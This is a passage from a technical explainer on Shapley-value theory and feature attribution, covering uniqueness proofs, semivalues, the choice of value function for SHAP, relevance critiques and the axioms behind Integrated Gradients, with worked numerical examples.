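This average satisfies the axioms. Every row adds up to 8 because the worth rises from 0 to v(N) = 8 as the players join, so the averaged shares also add up to 8. Two players with the same role get the same share because each order has a counterpart with those players swapped. Dummy and additivity hold in each row and therefore in the average.

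### The uniqueness proof

The harder half of the theorem is that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Gevaert and Saeys prove this using *unanimity games*, in a proof based on one by the game theorist Pradeep Dubey. For a non-empty set of players R, the unanimity game u_R assigns the value 1 to a coalition that contains all of R and 0 to any other coalition. Suppose a rule satisfies the four axioms, and consider the game c·u_R for any number c.

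1. A player outside R never adds anything, so by dummy that player gets 0.
2. Any two members of R have the same role, since a coalition that lacks either of them is worth 0. By symmetry, all members of R get the same share.
3. By efficiency, the shares add up to c, so each member of R gets c/|R|.
4. Every game is a sum of games of this kind in exactly one way, v = Σ_R c_R·u_R. We can find the coefficients by starting with single players and working up, since c_R is v(R) minus the coefficients of all smaller sets inside R.
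5. By additivity, player i's share in v is the sum of c_R/|R| over all sets R that contain i.

The axioms fix every share in every game, so at most one rule can satisfy them. The average over orders satisfies them, so it is the only one. Gevaert and Saeys assume *linearity*, which is additivity plus the condition that multiplying a game by a number multiplies its shares by the same number. Additivity is enough, because the first three steps work for any c, including negative ones.

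In the example, v({1}) = 2 gives c_{1} = 2. The other single features and the pairs have coefficient 0, and c_{1,2,3} = 8 − 2 = 6. The 2 and the 6 are the coefficients of the model's two terms. Feature 1 gets all of the 2, and the three features split the 6 equally, which again gives (4, 2, 2).

The theorem needs all four axioms. For each of them, some other rule satisfies the remaining three:

| Rule | Shares in the example | Sum | Axiom it breaks |
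|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (4, 2, 2) | 8 | none |
| Banzhaf value: average a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions, with equal weight | (3.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 6.5 | Efficiency |
| Single order 1, 2, 3 | (2, 0, 6) | 8 | Symmetry |
| Divide v(N) equally among all players | (2⅔, 2⅔, 2⅔) | 8 | Dummy |
| Divide v(N) equally among players who are not dummies | (2⅔, 2⅔, 2⅔) | 8 | Additivity |

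Dividing the total equally among all features violates the dummy axiom, because a fourth feature that the model ignored would get 2. Dividing it equally among only the non-dummy features satisfies that axiom but violates additivity. Under this rule, the game 2u_{1} gives (2, 0, 0) and the game 6u_{1,2,3} gives (2, 2, 2). These add up to (4, 2, 2), but the rule gives three equal shares for the sum of the two games.

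*Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that if we care about only one game, v, it is enough to impose the axioms on the games we can build from v and its subgames by adding and subtracting, rather than on every possible game. In a subgame, only some of the players contribute. In the example, the subgame for feature 1 is 2u_{1}, and subtracting it from v leaves 6u_{1,2,3}. The proof used these two games.

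### Young's theorem

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify as fair, because it concerns how games combine, not what any player deserves. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, working paper 1982, journal version 1985) replaces both additivity and dummy with *strong monotonicity*. Under this axiom, if v and w are games with the same players and player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w, then i's share must be at least as large in v. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

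Strong monotonicity implies that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. If these are the same in two games, the player's share in each game must be at least as large as in the other, so the two shares are equal. The proof uses only this consequence of the axiom.

The dummy property, that a player who never adds anything gets 0, follows from the other axioms. In the game where every coalition is worth 0, all players have the same role, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 0. A player who never adds anything in another game has the same marginal contributions as in this one. Attributions depend only on marginal contributions, so that player also gets 0.

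For the remaining shares, we write v as a sum of unanimity games, each defined by a set R of players, and assume the theorem holds for games with fewer terms. If a player is missing from some of the sets R, we can delete those terms without changing that player's marginal contributions. The player's share therefore stays the same, and in the shorter game it is the Shapley value. The players who belong to every R have the same role, so they divide the rest equally, as they do under the Shapley value. Young's proof is longer because it covers only games in which separate coalitions never lose worth by joining, so each intermediate game must also have this property.

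In the example, features 2 and 3 each contribute the same amounts in v as in 6u_{1,2,3}, where each gets 2, so each also gets 2 in v. By efficiency, feature 1 gets the remaining 4.

Young remarks that dependence on marginal contributions seems only slightly stronger than dummy. It follows from dummy and additivity, since a player with the same marginal contributions in v and w is a dummy in v − w. The original four axioms therefore already imply this condition, and people who doubt additivity can use it in a separate argument for the Shapley value.

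Symmetry is necessary even when monotonicity is assumed. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the attribution method SHAP in 2017, claimed that monotonicity makes symmetry redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) refutes this with a rule that adds players in one fixed order. Each player's share is its marginal contribution when it joins, so the share can't fall when all the player's marginal contributions rise or stay the same, and the shares add up to v(N). But if two players are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2, although symmetry requires equal shares.

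### What remains without efficiency or symmetry

Gevaert and Saeys classify the rules that become available when an axiom is rejected. Their classification comes largely from the game theorist Robert Weber and uses linearity and two further conditions. Under *strong dummy*, a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount. Under *positivity*, no share is negative if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth.

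| Axioms | Family | Player i's share |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity and dummy | marginal contribution values | any weighted sum of i's marginal contributions |
| Linearity, strong dummy and positivity | probabilistic values | a weighted average of i's marginal contributions |
| The same and efficiency | random-order values | an average over orders, with the same weights on the orders for every player |
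| Linearity, strong dummy, positivity and symmetry | semivalues | an average in which the weight of a coalition depends only on its size |
| All of these | Shapley value | an average over all orders with equal weights |

Two games are enough to show why the weights of a probabilistic value form an average. *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber, 1979) uses them for voting games, where every worth is 0 or 1. In the first game, T is a coalition without player i, and a coalition has worth 1 only if it contains T and at least one more player. Player i adds 1 to T and nothing to any other coalition, so i's share is the weight on T, and positivity means it can't be negative. In the second game, a coalition has worth 1 only if it contains i. Player i adds 1 to every coalition it joins, so i's share is the sum of the weights, which must be 1 by strong dummy.

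Probabilistic values can fail efficiency because the weights can differ from player to player. Weber proved that a probabilistic value is efficient exactly when all the players' weights come from a single probability distribution over orders. The Shapley value gives all orders the same probability, while the rule that produced (2, 0, 6) puts all the probability on one order.

Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, points out that without positivity the weights on the orders can be negative, as long as they add up to 1. For instance, we could add the results for the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 and subtract the result for 2, 3, 1. In the example this gives (−4, 6, 6). The shares still add up to 8, and the rule satisfies linearity and strong dummy, but feature 1 gets a negative share although it never lowers the output.

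Khmelnitskaya also extends Young's approach to rules without symmetry. For three or more players, the random-order values are the only efficient rules that satisfy dummy, make each share depend only on the player's own marginal contributions, and never lower a share when those contributions rise. Linearity again follows from these conditions and doesn't have to be assumed. The result fails for two players, because the rule that gives player 1 the smaller of their two marginal contributions and player 2 the larger of theirs meets all the conditions but isn't additive.

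### Semivalues and the Banzhaf value

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, describe all semivalues that apply to games with any finite number of players. A semivalue gives player i's expected marginal contribution when a number t is drawn from a probability distribution on [0, 1] and each of the other players is present independently with probability t. Every semivalue corresponds to exactly one such distribution. Dubey and colleagues prove a similar result for games with a continuum of players, the setting of the Aumann–Shapley value behind Integrated Gradients.

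In the example, feature 1 adds 2 in any case and another 6 if both other features are present, which has probability t². Features 2 and 3 each add 6 if the other two are present. For a fixed t, the shares are therefore (2 + 6t², 6t², 6t²):

- t = 0 gives (2, 0, 0), the effect of adding each feature alone to the baseline.
- t = ½ gives the Banzhaf value, (3.5, 1.5, 1.5).
- t = 1 gives (8, 6, 6), the effect of removing each feature alone from the input.
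- If every t is equally likely, the average of t² is ⅓, which gives the Shapley value, (4, 2, 2).

Dubey and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, which can be proved using unanimity games. If R has r members, each adds 1 when the other r − 1 are present, so the shares add up to r times the average of tʳ⁻¹. Efficiency requires this total to equal 1 for every r, so the average of t is ½, the average of t² is ⅓, and so on. Only the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has all these averages.

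The Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that satisfies *2-efficiency*, which requires that if two players merge into one, the merged player gets the sum of their previous shares. Suppose we treat features 2 and 3 as a single feature, perhaps because they encode the same fact in two columns. The pair adds 0 to the empty coalition and 6 to feature 1, so its Banzhaf value is 3, the sum of the two features' separate values of 1.5. Its Shapley value is also 3, but the two features had separate Shapley values of 2, which sum to 4. The merger also raises the Shapley value of feature 1 from 4 to 5, although the model has not changed. If the division of the input into features is arbitrary, this counts in favour of the Banzhaf value.

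Its main disadvantage is that the shares add up to 6.5 instead of 8. We could multiply them by 8/6.5, but this factor differs from game to game, so the rescaled shares are no longer additive. Rescaling can also have strange effects. Weber shows that in a voting game with three large voters and very many small ones, the rescaled shares of the large voters can be close to zero and then rise when one of them gives up a little voting weight.

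Weber argues that Banzhaf shares don't generally add up to the total because they rest on inconsistent assumptions. Suppose players arrive at random times between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf value gives each player the contribution they would expect to make if they arrived at exactly ½ and everyone else arrived at a random time. These assumptions can't hold for every player at once, so adding the shares is "a probabilistic analogue of adding apples and oranges". The Shapley value is the only semivalue that avoids this conflict. This is a good argument when the shares represent players' expectations. Features have no expectations, so for attribution the choice depends on whether the attributions must add up to the output. They must if someone will read them as a breakdown of a score, but not if the aim is only to rank the features.

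### Giving up symmetry for causal knowledge

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop symmetry in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Suppose feature 1 causes and completely determines feature 2, and knowing either is as informative about the model's output as knowing both. If v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 1, symmetry requires the shares (½, ½). Someone who knows the causal direction may prefer to credit only the cause, and adding the features in the order 1, 2 does this by giving the shares (1, 0).

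Asymmetric Shapley values are random-order values whose weights reflect what the user knows about causes. The *distal* version gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero weight to the rest. The *proximate* version puts the effects first. If the user knows no causal relations, both versions equal the ordinary Shapley value, so a little causal knowledge is enough to start using them. Frye and colleagues measure a coalition's worth by the model's expected output given the values of its features, which accounts for correlations between features.

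They applied the distal version to a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of accuracy, because it predicts many of the later features. The network's accuracy was 85%, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common class.

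The proximate version can test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions in which men and women tended to apply to different departments. In one set, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the other, men also benefited more often from referrals that the data didn't record. When department was placed before gender, gender's share was zero in the first set but not in the second. Ordinary Shapley values can't distinguish the two cases, because they also average over orders in which gender comes first.

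Asymmetric shares can also have a more concrete meaning than symmetric ones. Frye and colleagues used time order to compute asymmetric shares for a model that detects epileptic seizures from 178 successive measurements of brain activity. These shares fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 measurements, whereas the ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten across the series. The sum of the asymmetric shares up to a given time closely matched the accuracy of a separate model trained only on the measurements up to then.

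The axioms support this approach less than Frye and colleagues suggest. Frye and colleagues state that only the asymmetric Shapley values satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy, but the rule that produced (−4, 6, 6) also satisfies all three and is not one of them. Adding positivity makes the statement correct. Even then, the axioms allow a family of rules that can give very different attributions. In the running example, feature 2 gets 0 under the order 1, 2, 3 and 6 under the order 1, 3, 2.

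This freedom is a risk when the person choosing the order has an interest in the result. A lender could shrink the share of a sensitive feature by placing it after everything it influences. The admissions test uses the same kind of order for a good purpose, but it assumes that the choice of department is fair. If the college had discouraged women from applying to some departments, gender could still get a share of zero. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the method's benefits, and they advise having a domain expert verify them. They regard this as a trade-off for flexibility, not a flaw. That seems reasonable if whoever publishes the shares also publishes the order and the reasons for it, since a reader can't recover either from the shares.

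## Does Shapley's uniqueness carry over from games to models?

Shapley's theorem applies to games, in which every coalition has a worth, but most models have no output when some features are missing. To apply the theorem to a model, we must first choose a value function, a rule that defines the output when only some features are treated as present. The axioms then determine a unique attribution for that value function, but they don't determine which value function to use.

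### Three ways to leave a feature out

Let x be the input to explain, x′ a baseline and X a random input from the data. We write (x_S, x′_{N∖S}) for the input that takes the features in S from x and the others from x′. Three value functions are common:

| Version | v(S) | Values of the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, x′_{N∖S}) − f(x′) | those of the baseline |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_{N∖S})] − E[f(X)] | those of a random input, whatever x_S is |
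| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)] | those that occur together with x_S |

Suppose a model reads only its first feature, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the second feature is an exact copy of the first. Both are 1 half of the time and −1 otherwise, so the average output is 0. For the input (1, 1), the games are:

| Version | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
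| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) |

In the conditional version, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. The fixed-baseline version with baseline (0, 0) gives the same attributions as the marginal version.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that the marginal and conditional versions coincide when the features are independent. The marginal version is also the average of the fixed-baseline attributions over random baselines, but the attributions still depend on how we draw those baselines. For f = x₁x₂ with data that are (0, 0) or (1, 1) equally often, drawing whole inputs gives attributions of (¼, ¼) at (1, 1), while drawing each feature separately, as some methods do, gives (⅜, ⅜).

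### Axioms about the game and axioms about the model

The Shapley value satisfies its axioms for any value function, but those axioms concern v. A person reading an attribution cares about f. As Sundararajan and Najmi point out, a feature can be a dummy in the model without being a dummy in the game. They therefore restate the axioms for models and add others from the literature on cost sharing:

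| Axiom for models | Fixed baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: the shares add up to the output minus the reference output | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of the shares | yes | yes | yes |
| Dummy: a feature that the model never uses gets 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Symmetry: features with the same value and the same role in the model get equal shares | yes, if their baseline values are equal | only if the data treat them alike | only if the data treat them alike |
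| Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its share | yes | yes | no |
| Affine scale invariance: a change of units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the shares unchanged | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity: if a model rises with a feature at least as steeply everywhere as another rising model does, the feature's share is at least as large in size | yes | no | no |

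The conditional version can fail by a large margin. Suppose f(x, y) = y² and the data are almost always (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, with a very rare (5, 5). At (5, 5) the output exceeds the average by 22.5. Either feature's value identifies this input, so each gets 11.25, although the model never uses x. The conditional version can also violate demand monotonicity. If f(x, y) = 100x + y and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output but lowers y's share from about 16.1 to −7.9, because a high y suggests a low x in these data.

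The marginal version's failure is milder. Suppose x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. At x = 2, the share of x is 0.03 in the model √x + y. In the model x + y, which is steeper in x, the share is 0 because 2 is the average value of x.

Sundararajan and Najmi also list linearity among the conditional version's failures, but this is a mistake. In their example, y's attribution is 22.5 for the model y² when y is the only feature in the game, 0 for the model x, and 13.25 for the sum x + y². If both features stay in both games, y's attribution is 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25. Linearity holds as long as the features and the distribution stay fixed, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations.

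One test applied the conditional version of the Shapley value to a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also got non-zero shares. If all of a patient's values are unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same share. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data is enough to make the values unique. The equal shares result from using the raw data as the distribution. Treating nearby values as equal reduces this problem, but the shares then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

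### A uniqueness theorem for models

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the fixed-baseline version, which they call Baseline Shapley. They state that, apart from technical conditions, it is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry. This is false as stated, because doubling every Baseline Shapley attribution gives another method that satisfies all five. The theorem also needs efficiency, which is included in the Friedman and Moulin cost-sharing theorem that the proof relies on.

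With efficiency added, the proof works by turning each attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems:

1. By affine scale invariance, we can shift each feature so that its baseline value is 0 and flip its sign if necessary, so that the input has no negative values.
2. If the model sometimes falls as a feature rises, we add a large enough multiple of the sum of the features to make it rise everywhere. The original model is then the difference between two models that never fall.
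3. Friedman and Moulin's theorem fixes the shares for each of these, and linearity fixes the shares for their difference.

The standard four axioms are not enough here, because features can change gradually. Infinitely many methods satisfy all four, including Integrated Gradients.

This theorem is about models, but it assumes that an explanation compares the input with a single baseline. The marginal and conditional versions need a distribution instead, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. The user must also choose the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi see as useful flexibility. For a refused loan, for example, the baseline can have the applicant's own age, so that age gets no share and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

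### The case for the conditional version

To compute the marginal version for the copied feature, we have to run the model on (1, −1), an input that never occurs, so the result depends on behaviour that no real case can show. The models x₁, x₂ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ give the same output on every input that can occur, but their marginal attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (6, −5). The conditional version gives (½, ½) for all three. The three models also fit any training data equally well, so which of them a training algorithm produces may be an accident.

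The conditional version can also show a dependence that the marginal one hides. Suppose x₂ is a protected attribute, such as sex, and a lender removes it from the model but keeps a feature that reveals it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". The protected attribute is functionally irrelevant, because the model doesn't use it, but it is not statistically irrelevant, because it predicts the decision. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, requires statistical irrelevance, so the marginal share of 0 could falsely reassure an auditor checking for it.

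Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, that a non-zero conditional share could lead an auditor to think the model uses an attribute when it doesn't. Both concerns are reasonable, and the choice should depend on what the auditor wants to know. For a yes/no decision, the auditor can check demographic parity without any Shapley value, since parity holds exactly when the conditional v({2}) is 0 for every value of the attribute.

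The main practical drawback is that conditional expectations are hard to estimate when there are many features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, uses the marginal one by default, as Sarpong and Commey note. TreeSHAP, the algorithm for decision trees, offers a choice between a marginal version and an approximately conditional one. Two people who report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

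### Repairing SHAP's uniqueness claim

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee claimed that only one additive attribution has three properties:

- Local accuracy is another name for efficiency.
- Missingness means that a feature marked as absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity, applied to the value function.

They relied on Young's theorem but left out his symmetry axiom, which does not follow from consistency, as the fixed-order rule shows. Sundararajan and Najmi published a counterexample of this kind in 2020, but Sarpong and Commey still state the result without symmetry in their 2026 survey.

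van Batenburg found that simply restoring the axiom makes matters worse, because symmetry between *all* features contradicts the other properties. Suppose feature 1 is present in the input and feature 2 is missing. Let the value function be 0 for no features, 1 for either feature alone and 2 for both. The features have the same role, so symmetry requires equal shares. Missingness gives feature 2 a share of 0, so feature 1 must also get 0. But the actual output, with only feature 1 present, is 1, and local accuracy requires the shares to add up to 1.

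The formula in the claim is also wrong, because its weights don't match the coalitions. In van Batenburg's example, which has two present features and one missing feature, the shares add up to 1 instead of 2.

The repair restricts two of the axioms to the features that are present:

- *Restricted symmetry* requires equal shares for two present features if they would add the same to every coalition of other present features.
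- *Restricted consistency* compares a feature's contributions in two models only over coalitions of present features. If they are at least as large in one model, so is the share.

Together with local accuracy and missingness, restricted consistency leaves only the Shapley value, computed as if the present features were the only players. The proof translates each model into a game among the present features. Two models with the same game have the same marginal contributions, so restricted consistency gives them the same attributions. For games, restricted consistency becomes strong monotonicity and local accuracy becomes efficiency. Every game also comes from some model, because we can choose a model's outputs freely on the inputs that represent the coalitions, so Young's theorem applies.

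The repaired theorem still takes the value function as given. It also assumes that each coalition corresponds to a single input, as in the fixed-baseline version. The marginal and conditional versions average the model's output over many inputs, so the proof does not directly cover SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it.

Another variant, DeepSHAP, loses the guarantee for a different reason. It speeds up the computation for neural networks by applying the Shapley value one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi consider x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0). If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the shares are (¼, ¼, ½), but if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are (½, ¼, ¼). Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives ⅓ each.

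### Can an irrelevant feature get the highest score?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient reason for that decision. They argue that a measure of importance should not rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, and they show that exact Shapley values can violate this requirement.

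One of their classifiers has four yes/no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient reason is that features 2, 3 and 4 are all 0, which makes the output 0 whatever feature 1 is, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

To compute the Shapley values, they treat all 16 inputs as equally likely, so the marginal and conditional versions coincide. The table shows how the average output changes when we fix feature 1 at 0:

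| How many of features 2–4 are already fixed at 0 | Average output before fixing feature 1 | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the four cases are equally likely, so feature 1 gets the average change, 11/64 or about 0.172. All the scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, so the other three features get about −0.120 each. Feature 1 therefore has the largest score in absolute value, although it is irrelevant.

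One could reply that its sign is different, since feature 1 pushes the output towards 1. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that feature 1 plays no part in producing or changing this output. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one for at least one input, and in 11.7% this happens with scores of the same sign. These percentages overstate how often the problem affects a single decision, because a function is counted if any of its 16 inputs is affected. The reversal occurs in about 10% of all function-input pairs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the reversal can occur with any number of features.

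A relevant feature can even get a score of exactly 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a model whose output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −½ for x₂ = 0 and 3/2 for x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), the value of feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but the SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and ¼ for feature 2. Fixing feature 1 raises the average output by ¼ if feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by ¼ if feature 2 is known, so the two effects cancel. Baseline Shapley can also give feature 1 a score of 0. If the outputs for x₁ = 0 are changed to 0 and 2, the scores relative to the baseline (0, 0) are 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2.

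None of this contradicts Shapley's theorem. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero only for features that the model never uses, and the four-feature classifier uses feature 1, for example at (0, 0, 0, 1). The scores correctly describe how the average output changes as we learn more about the input. Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. Many people treat the feature with the highest score as the reason for the decision, which would be an error here.

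### Scores built from sufficient reasons

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé and colleagues blamed the value function instead and proposed a new one. Their v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S at their values in x guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, "the same" can mean within a chosen tolerance. In the four-feature example, v(S) is 1 exactly when S contains features 2, 3 and 4. This is a unanimity game, so the scores are (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). In the model whose scores were (0, ¼), the new scores are (1, 0).

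Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new score is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1, and a score is 0 only if all the contributions are 0. A relevant feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason and contributes 1 when it joins the rest of that reason. Conversely, if a feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient reason. That reason must include the feature, because otherwise the original set would already have been sufficient.

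Every Shapley value stays the same if we use contrastive explanations, where v(S) is 1 when changing only the features in S *can* change the output. The values also don't depend on how we number the classes, so they work for classes with no numerical order, such as "cinema" and "beach".

The new scores are harder to compute. For some logic circuits, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but computing the new ones is NP-hard. *The Explanation Game* adopted the new value function in 2025, and nuSHAP now approximates the scores by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, nuSHAP tests whether a set of features is sufficient only on a sample of inputs, so its scores can rest on sets that are sufficient on the sample but not for the whole model.

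*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on 11 datasets. It scores the overlap between their rankings of the top five features from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The paper reports "essentially no correlation". That fits images of handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.0, but not a dataset of iris flowers, where it was 0.84. The comparison shows that the tools often measure different things, but the case for the new scores depends on the proof about relevance.

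The correction also has drawbacks that its proponents don't emphasise. The new scores always add up to 1, so they no longer break down the model's output, and they are not linear in the model. Take two features that can each be 0 or 1, and the input (1, 1). The model x₁ gives the scores (1, 0) and the model x₂ gives (0, 1), but their sum gives (½, ½) rather than (1, 1). With no tolerance, 100x₁ + x₂ also gives (½, ½), although feature 1 matters a hundred times as much. A tolerance of 1 changes this to (1, 0), so the result can depend on the tolerance the user chooses.

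The new scores also don't settle the dispute over copied features. Suppose f = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The scores are (1, 0) if we count every combination of values as possible. If we count only inputs in which the two features are equal, the scores are (½, ½), because either feature alone guarantees the output.

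## Which axioms single out Integrated Gradients?

Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Features such as income or pixel brightness can also change gradually, so there are infinitely many paths from the baseline to the input. Every path gives an attribution method that satisfies efficiency, linearity and dummy. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, uses the straight path. Its inventors argued in 2017 that a few natural axioms lead to this path. Both steps of their argument failed, and the theorems that now single out the method need further axioms.

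### Path methods

A *path* from the baseline x′ to the input x gives a position γ(t) for every t from 0 to 1, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. A *path method* follows the path and credits each feature with the changes in output that its own movement causes:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with feature i alone, and dγᵢ/dt is the speed at which feature i moves. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, uses the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each feature then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the formula becomes:

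IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Efficiency, which papers on Integrated Gradients call completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(dγᵢ/dt). Integrating each term gives one feature's attribution, so the attributions sum to the integral of the whole rate, which is the total change f(x) − f(x′). Linearity holds because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. Dummy holds because the derivative with respect to an unused feature is 0.

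Take f = x₁x₂² at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The two derivatives are x₂² and 2x₁x₂.

| Route | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | ∫ t² dt = ⅓ | ∫ 2t² dt = ⅔ |
| Feature 1 moves first | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 moves first | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders (Baseline Shapley) | ½ | ½ |

If feature 1 moves first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. Feature 2 then raises the output to 1 and gets all the credit.

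Integrated Gradients is also a Shapley value, but with many more players. Suppose we divide each feature's change into a huge number of equal steps, treat every step as a player, and let the players join in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction of each feature's steps has joined, so nearly every order traces a path close to the straight line. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed this idea in 1974, and economists use it to share costs, calling it the Aumann–Shapley method.

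### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues started from two axioms that existing methods violated. *Sensitivity(a)* says that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient at the input violates this axiom. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Integrated Gradients gives the correct total of 1.

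*Implementation invariance* says that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, violate this axiom. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), a common building block of neural networks, and compare two networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

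f and g give equal outputs for every input. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In f, the number inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, with 3 coming from x₁ and −1 from x₂. DeepLIFT halves these contributions to match the rise in output and gives (1.5, −0.5). In g, the same number rises by 1, with 2 coming from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so DeepLIFT gives (2, −1). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

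All path methods satisfy implementation invariance, because they use only the function's derivatives. The axiom excludes methods such as DeepLIFT but doesn't help us choose a path.

### Why the cost-sharing theorem didn't carry over

In their 2017 uniqueness argument, Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and efficiency. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features equally.

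For the first step they cited Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. In that setting, each feature is one person's demand for a service, and f is the cost of meeting all the demands. Friedman proved that a method satisfies efficiency, additivity and dummy exactly when it is an average of *monotone* path methods, in which no feature ever moves away from its final value. His theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative.

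A neural network's output can fall when a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that without Friedman's condition on shares, the axioms also allow paths that turn back. Their counterexample is f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), on a path with three legs:

| Leg | Change in output | Credit goes to |
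|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (0, 1) | 0 | – |
| (0, 1) → (1, 1) | +1 | feature 1 |
| (1, 1) → (1, 0) | −1 | feature 2 |

The attributions are (1, −1). This method satisfies all four axioms. However, no average of monotone path methods produces these attributions, because the only monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) runs along the first axis and gives (0, 0).

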